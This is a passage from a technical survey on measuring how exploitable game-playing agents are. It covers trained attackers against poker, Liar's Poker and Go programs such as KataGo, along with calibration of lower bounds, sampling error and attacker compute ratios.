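Holeček and Lisý also checked for attackers that had trained too little. An attacker could copy the victim's policy for the seat it plays, so a best response must win at least as much as that copy would, and an attacker that wins less has fallen short. None of the attackers behind their main results failed this test. The test detects only gross failures, since an attacker can win more than the copy and still miss most of the victim's weaknesses.

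### A small attacker against a Liar's Poker agent

Liar's Poker is a bluffing game. In a reduced two-player version, each player holds three private digits, each a 1, 2 or 3. The players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears in the two hands combined, such as "four 2s", and every bid must be higher than the last. Instead of bidding, a player may challenge the last bid. The challenged bidder can then stand by it or make one higher bid. The final bidder wins one unit if the bid is true and loses one unit if it is false.

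In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used R-NaD to train an agent called Solly to play this game. They then froze Solly and trained attackers against it with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method in which a neural network learns to estimate $Q(I,a)$. A DQN attacker stores steps from its past games and repeatedly draws small batches of them. For each step, it moves its estimate for the chosen action towards the payoff plus its highest estimate for the next turn, as in the equation above. During training, it sometimes acts at random to discover better actions. In the tests, the attackers always took the action with the highest estimate.

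Dewey and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each seat. Each had three hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 1 million steps. An attacker with layers four times as large did no better. The table gives Solly's results in the two-player game, with standard errors.

| Solly's opponent | Hands | Hands Solly won | Units Solly won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, a language model | 1,000 | 60% | 19 ± 3 |
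| o3, a language model trained to reason | 1,000 | 55% | 9 ± 3 |
| Five elite human players | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
| Trained attacker | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |

If both players opened the bidding equally often, the values of the two seats cancel, and Solly's averaged exploitability is at least about 0.12 units per hand. The match against the human experts could not have revealed a weakness of this size, because its standard error was almost as large as the loss. The attacker only needed to learn how one fixed opponent bids, without becoming an expert at Liar's Poker in general.

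Dewey and colleagues call the result a lower bound and note that an optimal attacker might find better exploits. The test with the larger network suggests that network size did not limit the score, but longer training or better exploration might still have raised it.

### ISMCTS-BR: searching with the victim's own policy

A DQN attacker has to learn from the results of its games how the victim tends to reply. An attacker that can query the victim's policy can instead look ahead using the victim's real probabilities, as LBR does. Timbers and colleagues extended LBR into information set Monte Carlo tree search best response (ISMCTS-BR), which replaces LBR's one-step search with a deeper one and its poker formula with a trained neural network.

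Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores possible continuations through many simulated games. Before each move, ISMCTS-BR repeats four steps:

1. It samples the hidden information, such as the victim's cards, to obtain one complete history $h$ that fits what the attacker has seen.
2. It plays forward from $h$. On the victim's turns, it draws a move from the victim's policy. On its own turns, it favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for actions that its network recommends and the search has rarely tried.
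3. When it reaches a position that is new to the search, it stops and takes the network's estimate of the position's value. If the game ends first, it takes the actual payoff.
4. It adds this value to the running averages for the attacker's decisions along the way.

After the last simulation, the attacker chooses its move based on how often the search tried each option. The search keeps one set of averages for each information set, so the attacker cannot act as if it could see the victim's cards.

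The sampling in the first step has to follow the victim's policy. If $r(h)$ is the reach probability used in the exact calculation, the correct probability of sampling $h$ at information set $I$ is

$$P(h\mid I) = \frac{r(h)}{\sum_{h'\in I} r(h')}.$$

Earlier versions of this search did not sample from this distribution, so they do not converge to an exact best response. In Kuhn poker, for example, suppose the attacker holds the queen and checks, and the victim bets, which it does only with the king. Folding loses one chip and calling loses two, so the attacker should fold. A search that dealt the victim a jack half the time would value the call at 0, and the attacker would call and lose the extra chip every time.

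The network learns from the attacker's games against the victim. For each information set it outputs a value $v$ and a probability for each action, $p(a)$. Training moves $v$ towards the final payoff $z$, and $p(a)$ towards $m(a)$, the share of simulations in which the search chose action $a$. It does this by minimising

$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a m(a)\log p(a) \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and the last term keeps them small. The search improves on the network's first guesses, and the network learns to make those improved choices straight away. The next search then starts from better guesses. AlphaZero learns in the same way, except that it plays both sides.

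The method needs a list of everything the victim might be hiding and the probability of each possibility. That is practical for the 1,326 possible hands in hold'em, but not for games with vast amounts of hidden information. The requirement for the victim's exact policy is easier to relax. If the victim is slow, or returns only a move without probabilities, the attacker can search with an approximate copy of it. Errors in the copy weaken the attacker but, as with LBR, do not invalidate the bound.

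Timbers and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR on victims with known best responses, and it usually came close to the correct answer. They then ran it against a reproduction of Slumbot 2016, built with files from Slumbot's author. The attacker could fold, call, bet the pot or go all in, and it won 1,259 mbb/h. The reproduction would have lost less by folding every hand, so the attack exposed a serious weakness. LBR had won less from the original Slumbot, 522 and 763 mbb/h, when it could choose its actions in every round.

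However, LBR had won 4,020 with the same four actions when it waited until the last two rounds to use them. The trained attacker could also have waited. If the reproduction was faithful, it won less than a third of what was available because it never learned to do so. Still, ISMCTS-BR needs no such advice from poker experts and can be used in other games, even where a hand-tuned attacker would win more.

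Training an attacker is also very slow for small games. In an earlier version of their paper, from 2020, Timbers and colleagues report that training an attacker for Leduc poker took 150 seconds, while computing an exact best response took 30 microseconds. They see no strong reason to train an attacker when an exact calculation is feasible.

### Victim-play and Adversarial MCTS

Go has no hidden information to sample, but the attacker still has to predict the victim's replies. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's moves, because the opponent is a copy of itself. An attacker that did this would wrongly expect the victim to play like the attacker. Suppose a trap wins (+1) if the victim replies carelessly and loses (−1) otherwise. A search that assumes the correct reply values the trap at −1 and avoids it. If the victim actually replies carelessly 90% of the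 time, the trap's expected value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

Wang and colleagues trained an agent to attack KataGo using a modified version of KataGo's own training program. One of their two main changes was victim-play, in which the attacker plays its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo (the victim) and learns only from positions where it is the attacker's turn. Learning from the victim's turns as well would teach the attacker to imitate the victim.

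The other change is the search, Adversarial MCTS, which treats the two players differently. At the victim's turns, it draws a move from a model of the victim. At its own turns, in position $x$, it chooses the move to the position $y$ that maximises

$$\bar V(y) + \alpha\,p(y\mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(y)}.$$

Here $\bar V(y)$ is the average value found so far from $y$ onwards, $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability the attacker's network gives to the move, and $S$ counts the positions the search has explored from a given point. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. The averages and counts leave out unfinished positions in which the victim is to move, which the attacker's network never trains on.

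Wang and colleagues describe four ways to model the victim.

| Version | How it predicts the victim's move | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Samples from the victim's policy network | Cheapest, but underestimates a victim that searches |
| A-MCTS-S++ | Averages the network's output over rotated and reflected boards, as KataGo does | Up to eight times the cost of simulating the victim |
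| A-MCTS-R | Runs a new search at every turn of the victim | Multiplies the attacker's cost by the victim's number of visits |
| A-MCTS-VM | Uses a copy of the victim's network, retrained on the victim's moves against this attacker | About as cheap as A-MCTS-S during play, but requires the victim's weights |

The last version is only a proposal. The third is the most faithful, but it quickly becomes impractical as the victim searches more. If the victim uses 4,096 visits, the attacker needs thousands of times more computation. The third version can still help a great deal against a victim that searches a little. Against KataGo with eight visits, one attacker trained only against KataGo without search won 15% of its games using the model that needs less computation, and 88% using the full model.

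Wang and colleagues nevertheless trained their main attackers, including the one that beats KataGo at superhuman settings, using the model of the victim that takes less compute. In that attacker's later training games, the victim searched as it would in a real game. The attacker's search might underestimate the victim's strength, but its network learned from the results of those games.

Wang and colleagues distinguished an exploit from ordinary strength by looking for a cycle, in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the attacker. Their attackers beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. A lower bound on exploitability doesn't require a cycle, because a program that simply plays better Go is also a valid attacker. The cycle helps show that the attacker found a specific flaw.

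### When the attacker never wins

A new attacker with random weights loses every game against a strong Go or chess program. If every game is scored −1, its value network learns to predict −1 everywhere, and no move looks better than any other. The search then mostly follows the policy network's suggestions, so training the policy network on the search results barely changes it. An attacker that wins one game in a million by luck would need about a million games to produce its first useful training example.

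Poker attackers rarely go entirely without a training signal. Losing two chips is better than losing twenty, so an attacker can learn which actions are less bad long before it wins anything. But in games that end only in a win or a loss, an attack may fail because the attacker never won during training and so had no signal to learn from.

Timbers and colleagues explain their chess results this way, though those results appear only in the 2020 version of their paper. They trained their own AlphaZero and attacked copies saved at different points in its training. The attacker learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training batches, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. Three separate runs gave similar results.

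The later copies played far from perfectly. With search, the victim could beat Stockfish, a standard chess program, at level 5 but no higher. Stockfish at a higher level was therefore probably a better attacker than the one trained for the purpose. For chess, the 2022 paper by Timbers and colleagues reports only a test against an opponent that moves at random, in which the attacker won 90% of the available reward. Neither version reports a successful trained attack on a strong chess program.

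A curriculum gives the attacker a signal to learn from by starting it against opponents it can sometimes beat. Wang and colleagues could do this because KataGo's developers have published copies from its entire training run. They trained their strongest attacker in 28 stages. In the first eleven, it played increasingly late copies of KataGo without search. In the rest, it played the final copy with visits increasing from 2 to 131,072. The attacker moved on once it won more than half of its games, and they raised that threshold to 75% when the final copy began to search. Results are most informative when the attacker wins about half of its games, because an attacker that wins or loses almost every game has few contrasting results to learn from.

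A curriculum works only if something carries over from one stage to the next. Against KataGo, each stage had to leave the attacker able to win at least some games at the next, but the attacker also had to keep adapting rather than simply repeat one fixed trick. An attacker trained against one of the earliest copies did poorly against later ones, and an attacker trained against the final copy did poorly against the earliest. Wang and colleagues conclude that different copies have different weaknesses.

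Auxiliary targets let the attacker learn from games it loses. KataGo's network has extra outputs that predict things such as the opponent's next move and which player will own each point at the end of the game. These outputs do not choose moves, but training the network to produce them helps it learn about the game. Even when every game ends in the same result of −1, each one still provides hundreds of correct answers about who owned which points.

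A warm start is another way to win some early games. In the 2020 paper, Timbers and colleagues suggest starting the attacker with a network trained to predict the results of the victim's self-play games, though they had not tried this in chess.

In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) used warm starts for agents that learn competitive Pokémon battles by self-play and related methods. They first trained a network to imitate human players from game records, then improved copies of it by reinforcement learning. Their early experiments had suggested that a strong starting policy could help. An attacker could start from the same kind of network.

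Wang and colleagues started their attacker from random weights instead of KataGo's. They did not allow the attacker to see KataGo's weights, and they expected a random start to encourage a search for weaknesses instead of producing a slightly stronger Go player. Starting from trained weights can speed up early training, but it may steer the attacker towards conventional play and away from strange moves that a strong program handles badly.

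### AlphaZero in Go

For the 2022 paper, Timbers and colleagues used a victim that more closely matched the original AlphaZero. It trained for the full 800,000 steps and used 800 visits per move. To limit the compute needed for the attacker's search, they modelled the victim with its policy network alone, much as A-MCTS-S does. The attacker trained for 100,000 steps. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to play the games and four older TPUv2 chips to train the network.

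The attackers that won roughly 20% and 40% of their games against two versions of AlphaZero had trained directly against the full victim. Timbers and colleagues report raising the win rate to around 90% with a curriculum that increased the victim's visits from 1 to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800, while the attacker kept the same network. Wang and colleagues read the plot of these results as showing a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits, so 65% is the fair comparison with the earlier figures.

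| How the attacker trained | Victim's search | Attacker's win rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, against the version with the original value training | 800 visits | 20% | −0.6 |
| Directly, against the version with altered value training | 800 visits | 40% | −0.2 |
| With the curriculum | None | 90% | +0.8 |
| With the curriculum | 800 visits | 65% | +0.3 |

If the attacker played each colour equally often, its average payoff is a lower bound on the victim's averaged exploitability. The bounds in the first two rows are negative and therefore uninformative, although winning even 20% of games against a strong program suggests that the program has a flaw. The curriculum produced a positive bound against the victim at 800 visits. The victim also used 800 visits in the direct runs, so the low win rates in those runs mainly reflect how the attacker was trained.

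The 65% is more impressive if the victim was strong, but nobody had measured its strength against humans or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated it by chaining published results against other Go programs. One chain put AlphaZero with 800 visits among the top 300 human players, another among the top 100, and a third close to the best player in the world. A comparison through AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, put AlphaZero slightly above him. Such chains assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C by a predictable margin, and these attacks call that assumption into question. There is much less doubt that KataGo was superhuman in the later attack.

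### Wins that depend on how the game is scored

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not have avoided capture, and remove them before counting points. Most computer programs instead use rules that count every stone left on the board as alive. An empty area scores for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour, so a few hopeless stones can cancel a large territory. A program that passes before capturing them can lose a game that humans would score as an easy win.

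The Go wins in the 2020 paper by Timbers and colleagues were of this kind. The attacker kept playing until the board was almost full, then both players passed and the attacker won on points. Until the end, AlphaZero predicted a win for itself. Its network gave passing such a low probability that the search hardly explored it until late in the game, and then the search rated passing as a certain win. In one game, further search cut that estimate to 0.23, where 1 is a win and 0 is a loss, but by then the search had tried passing so many times that AlphaZero passed anyway.

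This attack was against the weaker victim, and the 2022 paper does not describe how its attacker won. We therefore cannot tell from the 65% alone how many of those wins would still count as wins under human scoring.

Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem with their first attacker, which beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. Some people argued that KataGo was only playing as humans do and would have won under human rules. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off the features that make KataGo pass more like a human. The games also used the scoring rules that were most common in its training, and KataGo receives the rules as part of its input.

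In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although it was one move from losing by about 86. The attacker's much smaller network predicted its own chances almost perfectly in the same games, so the positions were not hard to judge. KataGo had probably seen very few like them in self-play.

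These wins are legal under the stated rules, so the lower bound is valid for the game as scored. The critics are right that it may not carry over to a game with human scoring, which has different payoffs. To find out whether KataGo had other weaknesses, Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule that stops it from passing while passing could still change the result. The first attacker then lost every game. A new attacker, trained in the same way, learned to capture a large group of KataGo's stones, and those wins do not depend on how dead stones are scored.

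The added rule also created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever player moves first in a corner loses stones there, so the right move is to pass. The altered KataGo could not pass, so it had to give up the stones. An attacker that started from an early copy of KataGo, rather than from random weights, learned to set up these positions. It beat the altered program but lost to the original. The starting network can therefore determine which weakness an attacker finds, and one successful attack does not show how many others exist.

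### Recent attackers and a test without one

Most of these attackers train against one known victim. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent with a harder task. It faces various weak opponents in Kuhn and Leduc poker and uses earlier hands to exploit the current opponent. The paper reports the agent's winnings as a fraction of what an exact best response would earn, so results can be compared across opponents with very different weaknesses. Against an opponent with a fixed policy, memory of earlier hands cannot raise average winnings above those of the best response. The agent's average winnings are therefore still a valid lower bound on the best response's winnings, but probably a looser one than a dedicated attacker would give, because the agent spends some hands identifying its opponent.

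Language models have also served as opponents, without any training against the victim. In a further experiment, Dewey and colleagues had several models play against Solly and gave them the probabilities that Solly itself would use in their position. Most did better with this help, and some finished ahead of Solly. A model that copied Solly exactly should only break even, so any model that came out ahead had either departed from these probabilities in useful ways or been lucky. With 200 hands per model and one unit at stake in each, the standard error is about 7 units per 100 hands, too large to establish a small advantage.

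In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) relied on a human to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, their program for Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to him, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him extra for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

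This is a better test than an ordinary match, because Niemeijer had the time and the incentive to adapt. But his average payoff of −0.7 gives no useful lower bound on exploitability, and 20 games is far fewer than a computer attacker plays in training. KataGo's history is also a reason for caution, because enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before their attackers did.

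The original form of ISMCTS-BR could not attack Ataraxos, because Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements of pieces, too many to list with their probabilities. Ataraxos has the same problem when it searches, and solves it with a network trained to generate likely arrangements. An attacker could do something similar, though its search would be less accurate. It could also skip search and learn only from the results of its games, as the DQN attackers did against Solly.

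## How close the lower bounds come to the truth

Researchers cannot tell from winnings alone whether an attacker that wins 1,259 mbb/h has found nearly all of a victim's exploitability or only a small part of it. Calibration gives indirect evidence. Researchers run the attacker against victims whose exact exploitability they can compute, and record what share of that exploitability it recovers.

### Shares of a known answer

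Timbers and colleagues calibrated ISMCTS-BR, their trained attacker with search, against very simple players and rough approximations of an equilibrium. The simple players choose legal moves at random or, in poker, follow one rule whatever cards they hold. The approximations still make mistakes because they come from only ten iterations of the solver CFR+. The tests used poker, Goofspiel and Scotland Yard, a game in which players chase an opponent around a map. The four Scotland Yard maps were small enough for exact calculation.

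| Game | Random | Always fold | Always raise | Call or raise, half each | Always call | CFR+, ten iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% | – |
| Limit hold'em | 90% | 100% | 89% | 94% | 97% | – |
| No-limit hold'em, four actions | – | 100% | 77% | 95% | 99% | – |
| Goofspiel, 4 to 6 cards | 95–97% | – | – | – | – | 95.7–99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, small maps | 96–99% | – | – | – | – | 94.9–99.9% |

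The no-limit figures probably understate how close the attacker came to a best response. Timbers and colleagues had no exact best-response value for the players that raise, so they divided the attacker's winnings by 50 big blinds per hand, an upper limit on what a best response could win from those players. The attacker therefore won at least 77% of what a best response would win.

A random player makes mistakes everywhere, so an attacker easily finds profitable ones. The CFR+ policies are a harder test, and more iterations make them harder still. But the percentages lose their meaning as the exact exploitability approaches zero, because the same shortfall of 0.01 is 1% of an exploitability of 1 and 50% of an exploitability of 0.02.

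Timbers and colleagues also used these tests to develop the method, so some of its success may reflect tuning to these victims. In their 2020 version, the attacker recovered 99.6% against a random player in Leduc poker when it stored its learned values in a table, but 85.9% when a neural network estimated them, which suggests that some of the loss comes from the network's estimates. A table is infeasible in a large game, so the lower figure is more relevant.

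### Two attackers against the same limit hold'em players

In limit hold'em, we can compare ISMCTS-BR and local best response (LBR), the one-step search, against exact values. The table gives NashConv in mbb/h, with ISMCTS-BR results from both versions of the paper.

| Victim | Exact | LBR | ISMCTS-BR, 2020 version | ISMCTS-BR, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
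| Always call | 2,330 | 2,310 | 1,610 | 2,270 |
| Random | 8,800 | 5,690 | 8,710 | 7,960 |

LBR recovers only 65% of what a best response would win from the random player. It values each action as if no more betting will follow, so it ignores the chance that this player will fold to a later bet. That assumption is accurate against the player who always calls, and LBR comes within 1% of the exact value. Its lead of 40 mbb/h over the 2022 attacker could be luck, because each of those scores has a standard error of up to 30 mbb/h.

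ISMCTS-BR makes no assumption that would stop it from learning to beat a caller. It recovered 69% against the caller in 2020 and 97% in 2022, so the earlier shortfall came from the implementation or its training. Over the same period, the share it recovered against the random player fell from 99% to 90%. A calibration result therefore applies only to the implementation and settings tested, and a researcher who changes either should repeat the test.

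The two methods differ more in no-limit hold'em. Against the player who calls or raises with equal probability, LBR's best result was 24.4 big blinds per hand, while ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 out of a possible 50.

### CDBR: optimal play beyond the search depth

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) proposes an attacker that looks further ahead than LBR but needs no training against each victim. The attacker, continual depth-limited best response (CDBR), searches a fixed number of actions ahead and uses the victim's real policy during the search. Where the search stops, a value function estimates what each player would earn if both played an equilibrium from there on.

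Let $T$ be the part of the game that the search covers and $\pi$ the victim's policy. CDBR chooses

$$\tau = \arg\max_{\tau'} u_V^T(\tau',\pi),$$

where $u_V^T$ is the attacker's average payoff when the value function $V$ replaces everything after $T$. Once play moves on, CDBR keeps its earlier choices fixed and solves the next part in the same way. In a game with hidden information, the values at the edge of the search depend on how both players would have reached it. CDBR therefore runs many iterations of CFR, where an ordinary best response needs a single backward pass.

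With an exact value function, CDBR always earns at least the game value. An equilibrium policy would earn that much against any victim, and CDBR could choose such a policy at every step. The value function also assumes that the victim plays perfectly after the search ends, so the victim's later mistakes can only help the attacker. Errors in the value function or the solver weaken the guarantee. LBR has no such guarantee, and in Leduc poker it could no longer make a profit against a policy from 34 iterations of CFR.

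Milec and colleagues compared CDBR with ISMCTS-BR against random players. Each score is a share of what a best response gains over the game value. The second column is a baseline, the largest share any equilibrium policy can win from the same victim.

| Game | Best equilibrium policy | CDBR, 1 action ahead | CDBR, 3 ahead | CDBR, 5 ahead | ISMCTS-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 32.6% | 74.4% | 96% | 97.1% | 98% |
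| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 77.1% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 50.4% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 45.9% | 90.7% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

In four-card Goofspiel, a policy that takes no risks to exploit anyone can win 77%, so an attacker's 97% is less of an achievement than 98% in Leduc. CDBR also had ideal conditions, because Milec and colleagues computed the value functions for the small games exactly. In some of their other tests, searching deeper lowered its winnings. This can happen when the search finds an early mistake by the opponent, and exploiting it leads the attacker away from a much larger mistake later.

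Nobody knows the exact exploitability of Slumbot, a no-limit poker program, but it is at least as high as the average winnings of the best attack against it. With the same four actions, CDBR won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/h from Slumbot, LBR won 1,388 ± 150 and ISMCTS-BR had won 1,259. Going by these averages, ISMCTS-BR recovered at most 71% of Slumbot's exploitability, well below its usual share against simple players. Dividing its winnings by 0.95 to correct for a typical shortfall would have given an estimate of about 1,325 mbb/h, which is still far too low.

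Slumbot's author confirmed that all three attackers faced the same strategy, and that it differs from the one LBR had beaten by 4,020 mbb/h in 2016. The gap between 1,259 and 4,020 therefore doesn't measure how much ISMCTS-BR missed. Making LBR wait until the last two rounds had greatly increased its winnings against the older strategy, but it didn't help against the newer one.

### Sampling error

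Each of these scores is an average over a limited number of games. If the winnings from one hand have standard deviation $s$, the average over $n$ independent hands has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. A lower bound on exploitability uses only the bottom of the interval, which exceeds the true average about 2.5% of the time. Lisý and Bowling could therefore turn a score of 3,302 ± 122 into a lower bound of 3,180 with 97.5% confidence.

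Comparing two attackers requires the uncertainty of both. CDBR won 386 mbb/h more than LBR against Slumbot, and the margin of error on that difference is $\sqrt{137^2+150^2}\approx 203$, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. Timbers and colleagues gave no interval for ISMCTS-BR's 1,259 mbb/h. LBR's lead of 129 over ISMCTS-BR is smaller than LBR's own margin of 150, so their order is uncertain. CDBR's lead of 515 over ISMCTS-BR is significant unless the missing margin exceeds about 496. Milec and colleagues consider this lead significant if ISMCTS-BR played more than 50,000 hands.

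Researchers can also narrow an interval without playing more hands, by swapping the seats on each deal and averaging over the victim's possible hands. Neither changes the attacker's expected winnings, so the bound remains valid. Lisý and Bowling achieved a 20% reduction this way, which would otherwise have required about 56% more hands, since $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.56$.

### The best of ten attackers

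The best of several attackers gives the tightest lower bound, but its score will be partly luck if the researcher chooses and scores it on the same games.

Suppose ten attackers play a limit hold'em program and all of them would break even in the long run. Winnings have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand, and each attacker plays 10,000 independent hands. The standard error is

$$\frac{5{,}000}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 50 \text{ mbb/h}.$$

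Suppose ten attackers each win nothing on average, and their measured scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard error of 50 mbb/h. The highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best attacker will appear to win about 77 mbb/h. The chance that at least one of the ten has a 95% interval entirely above zero is $1-0.975^{10}$, or about 22%.

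The remedy is to play another 10,000 hands with the chosen attacker and report only the score from those hands. Its expected score is then zero, as it should be, and the extra test increases the number of hands by only a tenth. The same precaution applies to choosing the best training snapshot or the best set of allowed bets. Timbers and colleagues generally avoided lucky snapshots by averaging over the last five updates of the attacker's network.

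Selection bias is small when each attacker plays enough games. Holeček and Lisý scored each of their ten attackers per seat over 100,000 games. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the standard error of each score is at most 0.0032, and picking the highest of ten scores in each seat inflates the sum over both seats by only about 0.01. For the MMD agent in Battleship, the best attackers gave an approximate NashConv of 1.022 and the average attacker gave 0.831, so nearly all of the gap must reflect real differences between attackers. A single attacker per seat would, on average, have found almost a fifth less than the best of ten.

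The victims' training is random too, and repeated attacks on one victim don't measure that variation. Holeček and Lisý trained ten victims with each algorithm. In 13-card Goofspiel, they report scores of 0.356 ± 0.291 for R-NaD and 0.168 ± 0.139 for R-NaD with their learned model. The ranges overlap, but each ± value is two standard deviations of the individual victims' scores. The standard error of each average is one standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{10}$, which gives about 0.046 and 0.022. The difference of 0.188 is more than three times its combined standard error, so the learned model very probably lowered the score this attack produces.

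### When a failed attack is evidence of robustness

A failed attack is informative only if the attacker would probably have succeeded against a vulnerable victim. Suppose a victim has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and the attack never succeeds without one. If the attacker finds nine out of ten such flaws, a failure lowers that probability to $0.05/(0.05+0.50)$, or 9%. If it finds only one in ten, a failure lowers it only to 47%.

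Calibration can estimate that success rate if the test victims have the right kind of flaw. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* shows that an estimate from random victims can be badly misleading. It compares CDBR with ABD, an attacker that also accounts for the victim's real policy beyond the search depth. Against 1,000 randomly generated Leduc policies, CDBR won 2.475 chips per hand and ABD won 2.536, a difference of about 2%.

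The paper then tests a victim that only checks or folds in the first betting round. In the second round it bets when it can, but folds if its only other choice is to call. An attacker can bet immediately and collect the victim's one-chip ante, or wait and win more later. CDBR won 1 chip per hand and ABD won 4.2, so CDBR recovered at most about a quarter of the available winnings.

In an even simpler game, CDBR can miss a victim's weakness entirely. In a tiny version of Battleship, each player hides one ship on a 2×2 board, and the victim always fires at the top-left square last. An attacker who moves first and hides its ship there wins every game, for an average payoff of 1. When CDBR looked one or two of the victim's moves ahead, it earned 0.25, exactly the game value, so its lower bound on exploitability was 0, although the true figure was 0.75. With three moves of lookahead, it found the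 winning placement.

Planted flaws like this one make calibration possible in games too large to solve. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* uses the same flaw on a 5×5 board, where the game has more than $10^{50}$ possible histories. The right placement for the attacker's ship is known from the flaw, without searching all of them. In a harder test, the victim occasionally fired at the corner early. ABD still chose the right placement in 83 of 100 trials when it estimated each position from one simulated game, and in all 100 when it used five. A similar test for a poker program would alter its play in one rare situation and check whether the attacker finds the change.

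The size of the game matters as well. Rudolph and colleagues object to Leduc poker as a test for learning agents, and their objection applies equally to trained attackers. An attacker could recover 98% in Leduc without being able to handle situations it has never met. Rudolph and colleagues also made exact calculations for larger games such as Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, which allow a harder calibration test. For example, Holeček and Lisý's attackers could play against Rudolph and colleagues' Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe agents, whose exact NashConv is known.

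An attack method that is well calibrated on other victims may still have trained poorly against this one. At a minimum, the attacker should do as well as the best opponent already available, including a copy of the victim. Holeček and Lisý's best attackers always did at least as well as the copy, but the average attacker did worse than the copy against two of the ten victims in one group, R-NaD with the learned model in 13-card Goofspiel. That group also had the lowest scores in that game, so it may look robust partly because the attacks on it were weaker. Timbers and colleagues' failed attack on their chess program does not meet this requirement, because stronger settings of Stockfish could beat the same program.

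Another useful check is to attack earlier versions of the victim. Dewey and colleagues trained attackers against successive versions of their Liar's Poker agent, Solly. The attackers won about 1 unit per round from a version with 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 from much later ones. Dewey and colleagues conclude that Solly became harder to exploit. The early successes show that the attackers can learn the game, but the later versions may still have flaws of a different kind that these attackers are poor at finding. The conclusion would be stronger if more training, other random seeds and a different type of attacker all failed to raise the score.

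Sampling error can also hide a successful attack. An attacker that scores −10 ± 100 mbb/h may really win 90. The top of that interval limits only this attacker's expected winnings, not the victim's exploitability. A stronger attacker may still win. The poker program with unmerged hands, for example, beat LBR but lost to a full best response.

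## Attacker training compute as a share of the victim's

A successful attack on a Go program shows that a winning line against it exists, which was likely from the start. The amount of compute the attacker needed to find that line is more informative. Researchers usually report it as a compute ratio, the attacker's training compute divided by the victim's.

### Telling a flaw from a better player

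In their attacks on KataGo, Wang and colleagues tracked the attacker's training and playing time as well as its win rate. If they had considered only win rate, they could have "attacked" KataGo by training another copy for longer or letting it search deeper, and the copy's wins would have shown only that KataGo had room to improve. They also expected that finding a real flaw would take a lot of compute, because self-play tends to expose flaws that are easy to find during training.

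A low ratio does not prove that the attacker found a flaw, since a better training method can also produce a stronger player with less compute. For example, an early version of KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, an older superhuman Go program, after 513 V100 GPU-days of training (a V100 GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day). KataGo's training was several orders of magnitude more efficient than ELF OpenGo's, so the ratio would be tiny even though KataGo won by playing better Go.

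This is why Wang and colleagues also relied on the cycle described earlier, in which their attackers beat KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attackers. No single scale of strength can rank all three, so the attackers' success must depend on something specific to KataGo.

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both of the main attackers, winning overwhelmingly against the first and by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the second. The second attacker also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server over a month and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

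The attackers were at a disadvantage in these games because their search assumed that the human would move like KataGo. The researchers doubt that a more accurate model of the human would have helped much, since the attackers also did poorly against other versions of KataGo.

The cycle test is especially useful when the victim is not the strongest player available. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained KataGo for nine rounds to resist attacks, which made it slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The original KataGo had used 77% as much training compute as the retrained version, and beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. An attacker trained to exploit the retrained version won 59% of games against it when it used the same number of visits. Someone who saw only the compute ratio and the win rate could mistake the original KataGo for an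 attack. The games look very different, though, because the trained attacker wins by capturing stones that a human amateur would easily have saved.

### What the attacks on KataGo cost

Wang and colleagues' two main attacks on KataGo are the passing attack, which gets it to pass too early, and the cyclic attack, which captures a large group of its stones that forms a ring.

They trained the attackers on four types of processor. Generating games against KataGo took most of the compute, so they compared the processors by how fast each could generate these games. The table shows the conversion for the cyclic attack.

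| Processor | Days used | Equivalent A6000 days |
|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 61.8 | 38.8 |
| A6000 | 348.6 | 348.6 |
| A100, 40 GB | 299.7 | 500.1 |
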